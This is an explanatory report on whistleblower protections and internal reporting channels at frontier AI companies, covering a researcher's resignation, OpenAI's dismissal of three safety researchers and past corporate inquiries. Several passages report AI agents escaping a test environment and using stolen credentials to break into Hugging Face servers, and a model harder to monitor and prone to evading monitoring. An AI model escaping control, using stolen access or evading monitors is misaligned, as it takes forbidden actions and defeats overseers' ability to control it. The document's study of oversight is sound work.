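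They also want double back pay to include equity. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If such an engineer won her case after a year without work and the court counted only her salary, double back pay would come to about $557,000, which is what she would have earned anyway. The doubling would not compensate her for the risk she took or punish the company. If the court counted equity as well, she would receive about $1.1 million.

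The case is strongest for the amendment covering outside evaluators, because it would protect people with direct knowledge of a model without adding new recipients for their reports. Protecting public disclosure is harder to justify, because an employee could wrongly conclude that official channels were futile and could not retract technical details after publishing them. The EU accepts that risk under conditions much like those in the public disclosure amendment. Congress could reduce the risk by protecting public warnings but not the publication of technical details that would help someone reproduce the danger.

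### Enforcement so far

California has not yet published anything about how staff have used SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the state's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. In December 2026, the EU's protections had been in force for only four months.

A low number of whistleblower disclosures in California's first report could mean that AI companies are managing catastrophic risks well, that safety staff are afraid to come forward, or that SB 53 covers few people. The law requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, through either a workplace notice or a yearly written notice (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). But companies do not have to publish how many employees they consider covered, so outsiders will not know how many people could have made a disclosure.

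## Reporting channels inside the companies

Whistleblower law can forbid a company to punish an employee for reporting a problem, but employees usually report the problem inside the company first. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower reward programme showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter within their organisation. The outcome of an internal report depends heavily on who receives it and whom that person works for.

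### OpenAI's route from report to decision

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024 and opened it the next month. Staff can use the hotline, called the Integrity Line, at any hour (OpenAI, 2026). In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, which was then three pages long. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the channels ran through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

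Under the current policy, dated January 12, 2026, the Compliance team is in charge of the line. OpenAI (2026) defines misconduct as breaking the law or company policy, including intentional breaches of policies on developing AI safely. It separately defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm.

A misconduct report goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days.
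2. After a check for conflicts of interest, the company passes it to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security.
3. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues such as HR, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
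5. The employee hears back within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, OpenAI may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

An AI safety concern gets a looser review. Compliance and technical experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it is a business decision that the right people are already making. Otherwise they can pass the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (a staff body whose advice the leaders can override) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation and has no deadline.

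Suppose again that a safety researcher finds, nine days before a release, only a ticked box where a biological weapons review should be. If she reports a deliberate breach of policy, she should get an acknowledgement within two business days, but the 30-day update could come three weeks after the launch. If a review took place and she thinks it was careless, her report counts only as a safety concern, for which Compliance has no deadline. The policy does not delay the release in either case.

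### When the complaint is about the chief executive

Suppose instead that an employee reports the chief executive for falsely telling a colleague that the lawyers had waived a safety review, as Murati later accused Altman of doing. Everyone who might investigate works for him, directly or through a manager. The policy requires a check for conflicts of interest but does not say who takes over when every available investigator has a conflict.

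The investigator must then agree the outcome with the accused person's manager. A chief executive answers only to the board, and the policy says only that OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. Someone in Compliance would have to decide to take the allegations to the board, knowing that the chief executive could probably end their career at the company.

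OpenAI described a better route in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It said that staff could report to a board member or board committee, and that its investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. But the policy's list of channels does not mention the board, so an employee who relied on that list would not know she could report to the board.

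This gap has led to contradictory ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, gave OpenAI ten out of ten for having a separate channel for complaints about executives. But in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, found no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. AIWI assessed only the written policy, so its verdict is more relevant to a worried employee, who will probably read the policy and not the survey.

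Anonymity does not solve the problem either. The Integrity Line hides technical data that could identify the sender, and it lets investigators question her without learning her name. But if only three people heard the chief executive's remark about the lawyers, he can guess who reported it once he learns what the complaint says. Compliance would need to keep the complaint's contents from him, at least until it had secured the messages and interviewed the other witnesses.

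### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has not published its broader internal policy on violations of law and company rules. According to AIWI, staff can report a breach of the RSP anonymously through NAVEX, an outside firm's reporting system. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP. Under the first published version of the reporting policy, a report about that officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister.

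On March 24, 2026, Anthropic posted an updated version that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It also told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that staff could report to a board member or board committee. The institute still gave Anthropic a score of zero for a separate channel for complaints about executives, although OpenAI gave the same answer and scored ten. Anthropic's unpublished policy may include such a channel, but outsiders cannot check.

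Google DeepMind publishes even less and points to Google's general code of conduct. Its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) describe the most generous arrangements of the five companies. Under these arrangements, staff can report to a board member or committee. They should get an acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, they can take the matter to regulators. In July 2026 the institute scored Google zero on whether it acknowledges reports within a week, although Google had reported no changes. Publishing the policy would show whether the 2025 answers or the 2026 score is correct.

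Meta has a general whistleblower policy for its staff and in mid-2026 was developing another procedure for AI risks. Those reports would ultimately go to the company's internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer would therefore be among the recipients of a complaint that he had ignored a danger.

xAI told the institute in 2025 that its unpublished policy covered violations of law. It did not tick the options for safety concerns or for breaches of its own safety framework.

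| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Only for breaches of the RSP | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct | No |
| Who receives AI safety reports | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | Several offices, including legal and compliance | Chief AI officer and others (planned) | Managers, HR or legal |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no stated technical protection |
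| Direct route to the board | In its survey answers, not its policy | Yes, according to its survey answers | Yes, according to the company | None known | None known |
| Deadlines | 2 business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | None known | 7, 30 and 90 days, according to the company | None known | None |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta list or acknowledge specific kinds of retaliation that they forbid, while xAI said that its policy named none. OpenAI says it may dismiss people who retaliate. AIWI warns that promises not to retaliate do not usually give employees rights they can enforce in court, because most US technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them for almost any reason.

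The policies give the least protection to people who talk to the press. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct and, outside the EU, protects external reports only if they go to public authorities. In the institute's survey, however, OpenAI selected the option for broad protection of external disclosures, on a question that gave journalists as an example. It added in a note that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies.

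The Future of Life Institute judged that Meta undermined a reasonable written policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. She signed the agreement when she left the company. An arbitrator barred her from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach of the agreement.

None of the five companies is known to publish how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish such figures every year, according to the institute. Useful figures would separate safety concerns from workplace complaints and show how many cases led to a change, how long cases took and how many people later complained of retaliation. A small company might have to combine some categories so that nobody could identify the people involved.

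### Scores for speaking up

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for its speak-up culture. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In December 2025 they assessed twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

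The 25% score measures what OpenAI promised in a document and is weak evidence of whether its employees feel free to speak. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not keep their written commitments, that the criteria reward the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with frightened staff and a carefully drafted framework could score higher than one whose staff argue openly but whose framework doesn't mention dissent. The assessment also predates OpenAI's longer policy of January 2026.

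In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies from zero to ten on each of 29 items. It drew the items from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and added several specific to AI. It grouped the items under five headings and averaged the scores. The table compares these scores with those in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

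| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means little, because one doubtful item can change it. In July the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy plainly says that the Integrity Line allows it. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's. Removing the ten OpenAI received for the executive channel, which the policy does not mention, would bring the average back down to 5.4.

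The gap between those three companies and xAI is too large to come from one or two items, but it partly reflects secrecy, because the institute gives a zero wherever it has no information. Meta's score may also have risen partly because the company answered the 2026 survey. No company scored above zero for measuring how well its reporting system works or for having an outside body certify it.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

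The Future of Life Institute suggests judging a company's culture by whether at least 70% of staff agree, in an anonymous company survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the five companies is known to have published such a result.

Outsiders learn about companies' internal reporting channels mainly from people who chose to talk. *Call on AI companies* draws on interviews with insiders who did not know about their company's channels or did not trust them. Such interviews show that some insiders distrust the channels, but not how common that distrust is, because people with a grievance have more reason to agree to an interview.

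AIWI has designed a larger survey of AI company insiders but has apparently not published results. AIWI says it recruits people through routes that give some evidence of who they are and where they work, includes questions that only insiders are likely to answer correctly, and checks the answers for contradictions and suspicious patterns. It asks respondents whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their company evaluates reports.

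These checks should keep out most impostors, but they cannot make the sample representative, because both contented and frightened employees may ignore an invitation from a whistleblower group. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so comparisons between companies could rest on very few answers. A company could get a much better sample by surveying all its staff through an independent firm, if employees trusted the firm to keep their answers from management.

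The number of leaks is a rough sign that some staff prefer other routes. AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. Some of these insiders may have tried an internal channel first without success, and others may have leaked because they disagreed with a decision the company had considered properly.

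AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Using the official channel therefore does not guarantee safety. But the figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. If nearly all employees report internally first, they will make up nearly all the retaliation cases even if both routes are equally dangerous.

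### Evidence from other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

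Speaking up often hurt employees' careers. Among those whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

The study supports the view that employees notice things that professional monitors miss. It is weaker evidence that rewards cause more people to report, because health care differs from other industries in many ways, including how closely the government watches its own spending. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and problems that a company quietly fixed after an internal complaint, so it cannot show how often internal channels work.

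Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied those channels in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). NAVEX, whose system Anthropic uses, gave them records of more than a million reports from hundreds of listed US companies. An increase of one standard deviation in staff use of the system, roughly the difference between an average hotline and a fairly busy one, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over the following three years.

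Companies with more internal reports may have had fewer lawsuits because the reports let managers fix problems before anyone sued. But a company whose managers welcome bad news probably also treats people better in other ways, and would have fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. Stubben and Welch could not fully separate these explanations because they could not randomly choose which companies encouraged reports. It is harder to attribute the finding to differences in wrongdoing, since companies with more wrongdoing should have both more reports and more lawsuits.

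The results also suggest that a company with more reports does not necessarily have more problems. If OpenAI announced 400 reports in a year and xAI announced four, OpenAI's staff might simply trust the system more. Lawsuits can reveal problems such as a boss cheating an employee, but they are a poor measure of AI safety because nobody can sue over a dangerous release that happens to cause no harm.

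### An internal audit team that answers to the board

The internal audit team that Schuett proposes would also take reports from whistleblowers. Because it would answer to the board, typically through the audit committee, it would address the main weakness of OpenAI's published reporting route, which is that people who work for the chief executive handle complaints about him.

For this to work, the audit committee would have to appoint the head of audit, set their pay and have sole power to dismiss them. A complaint about the chief executive would go to both the head of audit and a named independent director at the same time, so that neither could suppress it alone. The auditors would secure the relevant records before the chief executive learned of the complaint. They would give the committee their findings by a fixed date or, if the complaint concerned a release, before that release.

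Few companies commit to anything close to this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for the role of internal audit in their safety frameworks. Some of the seven may have auditors who check the accounts but not AI safety.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down. An AI developer may release several models a year, and an unfounded complaint just before a launch could cost it weeks of revenue. The company could limit the delay by letting auditors hold a release only for serious allegations, and for no more than a few days unless the board's safety committee extended the hold.

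The auditors' competence is harder to guarantee. Auditors who knew no biology could still discover that a review marked complete had no report, probably in an afternoon. But judging whether a review was good enough takes people who understand the model and the danger, and most of them work for the company or one of its rivals. The audit team would need its own scientists or a budget to hire them from outside.

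Senior managers can also compromise an audit team's independence without controlling its pay, by delaying its access to records or offering its members better jobs elsewhere in the company. Schuett cites research on how hard it is for auditors to stay independent of management. The audit committee could meet the head of audit regularly without executives in the room, and ask each time whether anyone had refused a request for documents. This would still depend on the directors wanting to know. If they were close to the chief executive, they might receive a complaint about him on time and not act on it.

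## Resignations and dismissals in autumn 2026

Employees of a frontier AI company who do not trust its reporting channels can resign and say why in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in September 2026 and reached a very large audience. A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who say they were only doing their assigned work.

### Coxon's warning

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on September 8 in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, only the last four months of them at Anthropic, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said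 the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses its new abilities to improve itself again. He expected this to produce "superhuman systems that can hack anything", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). By his account, researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

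The press called Coxon a whistleblower, but a regulator would have found little to investigate in his best-known claims, which were about what his colleagues believed and where the companies were heading.

Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). Anthropic listed its shares about ten weeks later. Giving up that equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though not evidence that he was right, and he had only four months to judge the company.

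Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, he considered current models low-risk.

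Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and a colleague with the same information might say 1% or 40%. His remark about the missing plan is much stronger evidence, because he would be one of the first to know if Anthropic had one.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. The title is unfair to Hubinger, who was describing a danger he works to prevent, though people who never agreed to a one-in-ten risk may not care much whether he was warning or threatening them.

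### How far it spread and what it changed

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by September 9 and over 150 million the next day. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI received. About two-thirds of the views came within roughly a day. The number of people who saw the announcement is smaller, because one person can account for several views.

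The message was not new, as Lichtenberg observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Its timing probably helped it spread. In July OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The hack contributed to Coxon's decision to resign, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also gave the public a recent example of AI systems acting outside their developer's control.

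A Fortune reporter complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did ask other AI company staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026)).

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. But Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it would save other committees' staff from learning the subject.

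Coxon later repeated his warning in testimony, and the New York City Council held a hearing on October 5. The council can question witnesses and set rules for how city agencies use AI, but it has no power over how a company in San Francisco trains a model.

| Response | Link to Coxon's posts | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for a special session of Congress and a select committee on AI | Direct | No committee known |
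| Bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a human-operated "kill switch" | Lieu promoted it in the days after the posts | Not law |
| Bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Sanders announced the plan within days | Not law |
| New York City Council hearing | Probably direct | No known vote |
| Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators more access | Possible, but the summer's hacks are another likely cause | Anthropic promised METR the same access as its own staff; OpenAI says it remains committed |

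No vote in Congress can be traced to Coxon. By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, but sponsors had introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July, before he resigned. Many Democrats said they would act in 2027 if they won a majority, and they won the midterms in November.

If Coxon's posts had a real effect, it was most likely the promises about outside evaluators. Altman made OpenAI's promise on September 12, four days after the posts, and said his company would follow Anthropic's example. But neither company agreed to stop what Coxon objected to. As paddo noted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he mostly agreed with Coxon but then published a plan for the company to keep building.

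### Departures from OpenAI

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Outsiders rely on the safety reports to judge whether a model is safe to release, and Robinson's role put him in a good position to see how OpenAI treated inconvenient results. But the word "broken" does not identify what went wrong, and OpenAI's reply does not address its culture. The company could support its claim that it slows down when necessary by listing the releases it has delayed and explaining why.

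The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three other employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact at OpenAI for METR, which the company had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

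On October 7 an unnamed research leader told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The next day the three researchers published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises what they asked of OpenAI:

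- Keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company.
- Preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing.
- Let its safety researchers continue to talk openly with outside experts.

They wrote that the way OpenAI had dismissed them, and what it had said about them since, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.

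On October 9 OpenAI publicly defended firing three safety researchers, saying "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

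### What is agreed and what is disputed

OpenAI has not published its reasons for dismissing each person, so the only specific accounts come from the researchers.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | Records that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job"; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing | His messages to METR and OpenAI's terms for METR's inquiry |
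| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no secrets, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers | The documents he shared and his managers' replies |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes | Her request to the IT department, the access logs and her message to the executive |

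Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and accused them of mishandling information. Nobody seems to dispute that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke any policy, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed them if they had been less outspoken.

OpenAI's statements leave METR's role in the dismissals unclear. According to Forlini, the company did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But it told TechCrunch and NPR that the misconduct went beyond the researchers' dealings with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that those dealings were part of the complaint. METR declined to comment to NPR.

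The three also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The technique had raised concerns that the model would be harder to monitor. On September 9 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI why it had deployed Astra even though it acknowledged that the model would be harder to monitor and more prone to evade monitoring. Balesni worked on preserving the ability to monitor AI.

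CNBC reported that all three had also posted on X in September about safety or slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Those posts are unlikely to have caused OpenAI's investigation if it began before them, but the researchers' account becomes more plausible if it began soon afterwards. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated others who sent similar material to METR or kept access to a mailbox for too long.

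In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slower pace, and there have been no reports of mass dismissals. This is some evidence that OpenAI does not punish everyone who speaks up, although signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than showing outside investigators how a company's agents escaped.

Both explanations could also be true. OpenAI may have found a real but minor breach that it would have overlooked in someone who caused less trouble. In April 2024 it also dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly sharing information with outsiders. The Decoder noted that nobody outside the company knew what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the official ground was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier. He also said the company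 told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning.

Companies often have legal and privacy reasons for not discussing a dismissal in public, but these do not prevent OpenAI from telling the three in writing what they did wrong. Balesni has invited it to do so but expects it will not.

None of the three appears to have sued, and no outside review of the dismissals had become public by early December. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 31 that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists. As members of the minority party, they could not compel him to answer.

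### When talking to outsiders is the job

Outside evaluators need information the company has not published, so the employees who work with them have to share confidential material. The same message can be good cooperation or a leak, depending on whether the company had approved sharing the information.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator asks an engineer why monitors missed an agent's plan. The cause was a secret change to the model that had moved part of its reasoning out of readable text. Explaining this would reveal a technique that competitors would want to copy, but if she declines, the evaluator may publish a report that omits the main cause. She asks her manager, who tells her to use her judgement. Six weeks later, after a critical report, a different executive decides that she revealed too much.

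According to the researchers' letter, the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were also unsettled. The researchers called the investigation "without precedent" and wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time". If that is accurate, OpenAI should be able to show when each rule came into force and when it told the researchers, because an employee could not have followed a rule that was written after she sent the message.

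OpenAI has secrets worth protecting. Details of an unpatched security flaw could help a criminal, an evaluator's staff may have friends at rival companies, and a sincere researcher can share too much because he believes the public is in danger. These are reasons to agree on the limits before the evaluator starts. The company could list the types of material that staff may share, name someone who must answer doubtful requests within a day, and keep a copy of everything it sends. It could then punish only people who ignored a limit they had been told about. A board committee should approve any punishment, because the executives may be angry about what the evaluator found.

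Without such rules, other employees will learn to answer evaluators' questions as narrowly as possible. A company could then truthfully advertise that METR has access to its staff, even though the staff tell METR very little.

### Whether the law protected them

Korbak's messages to METR were probably not protected as whistleblowing by themselves, because neither of California's main laws lists outside evaluators among the people who may receive a protected report. The broader version of the federal bill that Gitau and colleagues proposed in July would apparently protect an evaluator who reports a danger, but not an employee who only tells the evaluator about it.

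Any claim would therefore depend on what the three told other people before OpenAI dismissed them. If Korbak told a manager that OpenAI was breaking the law or violating its published safety framework, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would probably cover that report. Balesni's contacts with directors and executives might count too, but only if he raised a violation of law or a danger serious enough to be covered by SB 53. Public posts by the three would not count. The October 8 letter came after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them.

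Legal protection also depends on their duties. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes two people who investigated the Hugging Face hack. Whether it also covers Wang depends on what her program did. If she never reported a danger or violation, whistleblower law would not protect her even if her account of the email is entirely true. All of this assumes that their jobs were in California.

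SB 53 places most of the burden of proof on OpenAI, and the company could hardly meet that burden against a strong claim without producing the investigation it has kept private.

### Leaving or staying

On October 8, the day the three published their letter, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In Hirschman's terms, he urged safety-minded staff to choose exit over voice. Coxon had already left, while Hubinger agreed with much of his warning but stayed.

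The case for leaving is that safety staff help a company move faster even when they disagree with it. They find faults that would embarrass it after a release, and their presence reassures regulators, customers and new recruits. If enough of them left together, the company would struggle to complete its own safety reviews and would have to explain why so many had gone. Those who left could also speak more freely, though they would still have to keep the company's secrets. The OpenAI dismissals strengthen this case, because raising concerns from inside is less useful if a researcher can lose her job for cooperating with an auditor.

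People who stay can reply that somebody has to do the work. METR could investigate the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI employees gave it records and answered its questions. Hubinger's admission attracted attention partly because he still worked at Anthropic. If worried researchers leave, the company may replace them with people who are less worried and less likely to make such admissions. Hirschman described a similar pattern on the Nigerian railways, where the customers most likely to complain about poor service switched to trucks instead.

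People who defend staying tend to overlook that a researcher who always finds a reason to stay cannot credibly threaten to leave, and that her managers will eventually notice. She also earns more by staying, particularly just before a share sale, so she has a motive to overrate her own influence.

Whether to resign should depend partly on a person's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so when he quit, slightly less effort went into the race he objected to. If an engineer who monitors agents for dangerous behaviour quits, the company may release the same model with less monitoring. Bengio's advice therefore carries more risk when safety staff follow it than when capabilities researchers do.

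The case for resigning also depends on whether management still listens. A safety researcher could write down, while she is calm, what would make her leave, such as a release without the promised tests or the punishment of a colleague for answering an auditor's questions. She could tell her manager and agree on the same conditions with several colleagues. If one of those conditions were met, they could resign together and say publicly which promise the company had broken, without revealing any secrets.

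## How an investigation after a governance crisis should be run

A board that receives serious allegations against its chief executive has to find out whether they are true while the executive still controls the staff, the records and often the company's lawyers. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 without a full inquiry, and the summary of WilmerHale's later review did not settle whether he had misled them. Boards at other companies had faced similar problems years earlier, with results both better and worse than OpenAI's.

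### Three earlier inquiries

Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in 2001 after hiding losses in partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had booked billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. At Uber, the engineer Susan Fowler wrote in February 2017 that the company had repeatedly dismissed her complaints of sexual harassment.

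| | Enron | WorldCom | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the inquiry | The board, through three directors led by William Powers, a law school dean | The board, through three new directors | Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, announced it; a committee of directors received the results |
| Who investigated | The law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, with accountants | The same law firm, with other accountants | Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and colleagues at Covington & Burling |
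| What the public received | A report of more than 200 pages, in February 2002 | A report of more than 300 pages, in June 2003 | 47 recommendations on 13 pages, in June 2017 |
| What followed | Hearings in Congress within days; Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004 | A court-appointed monitor; a jury convicted the former chief executive in 2005 | Kalanick went on leave the same day and resigned a week later, under pressure from investors |

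Powers and his colleagues found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships and that Enron had overstated its profits by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. They also criticised the board that had appointed them. WorldCom's committee identified more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries and found that executives had given directors untrue but plausible information.

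Uber's investigators interviewed more than 200 people, but the 13 pages that were published contained no account of what anyone had done. The first recommendation was to give some of chief executive Travis Kalanick's responsibilities to others, and no reason was published.

Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering later became part of WilmerHale. The firm knew how to write a detailed report for the public, so OpenAI's 2024 summary is probably short because that was all OpenAI wanted to publish.

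Enron and WorldCom were bankrupt by the time they published their investigation reports, so they had less to lose than OpenAI or Uber. But healthy companies have published theirs too. In April 2017 Wells Fargo's independent directors released a 113-page report on the bank's sales practices, after staff opened accounts that customers never asked for. The board took back another $75 million in pay from two former executives.

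### Starting the inquiry

Enron had held one inquiry before the Powers committee existed. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Lay gave her letter to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had advised Enron on some of the deals she complained about. The firm agreed not to second-guess the auditor's accounting. In October it advised that no wider investigation was necessary, and seven weeks later Enron filed for bankruptcy. The Powers report found that the scope and process of that first review had "largely predetermined" its outcome.

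A board can write down in advance which events start an inquiry. A sensible list would include a documented allegation that the chief executive misled the directors, a complaint that he punished someone for raising a concern, and any move to dismiss him over doubts about his honesty. When one of these occurs, a committee of outside directors should have to open an inquiry or record its reasons for declining. Nobody who works for the chief executive should be able to decide that the matter is too small to investigate.

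The same problem arises with dangerous incidents. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about last summer's hacks by AI agents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise.

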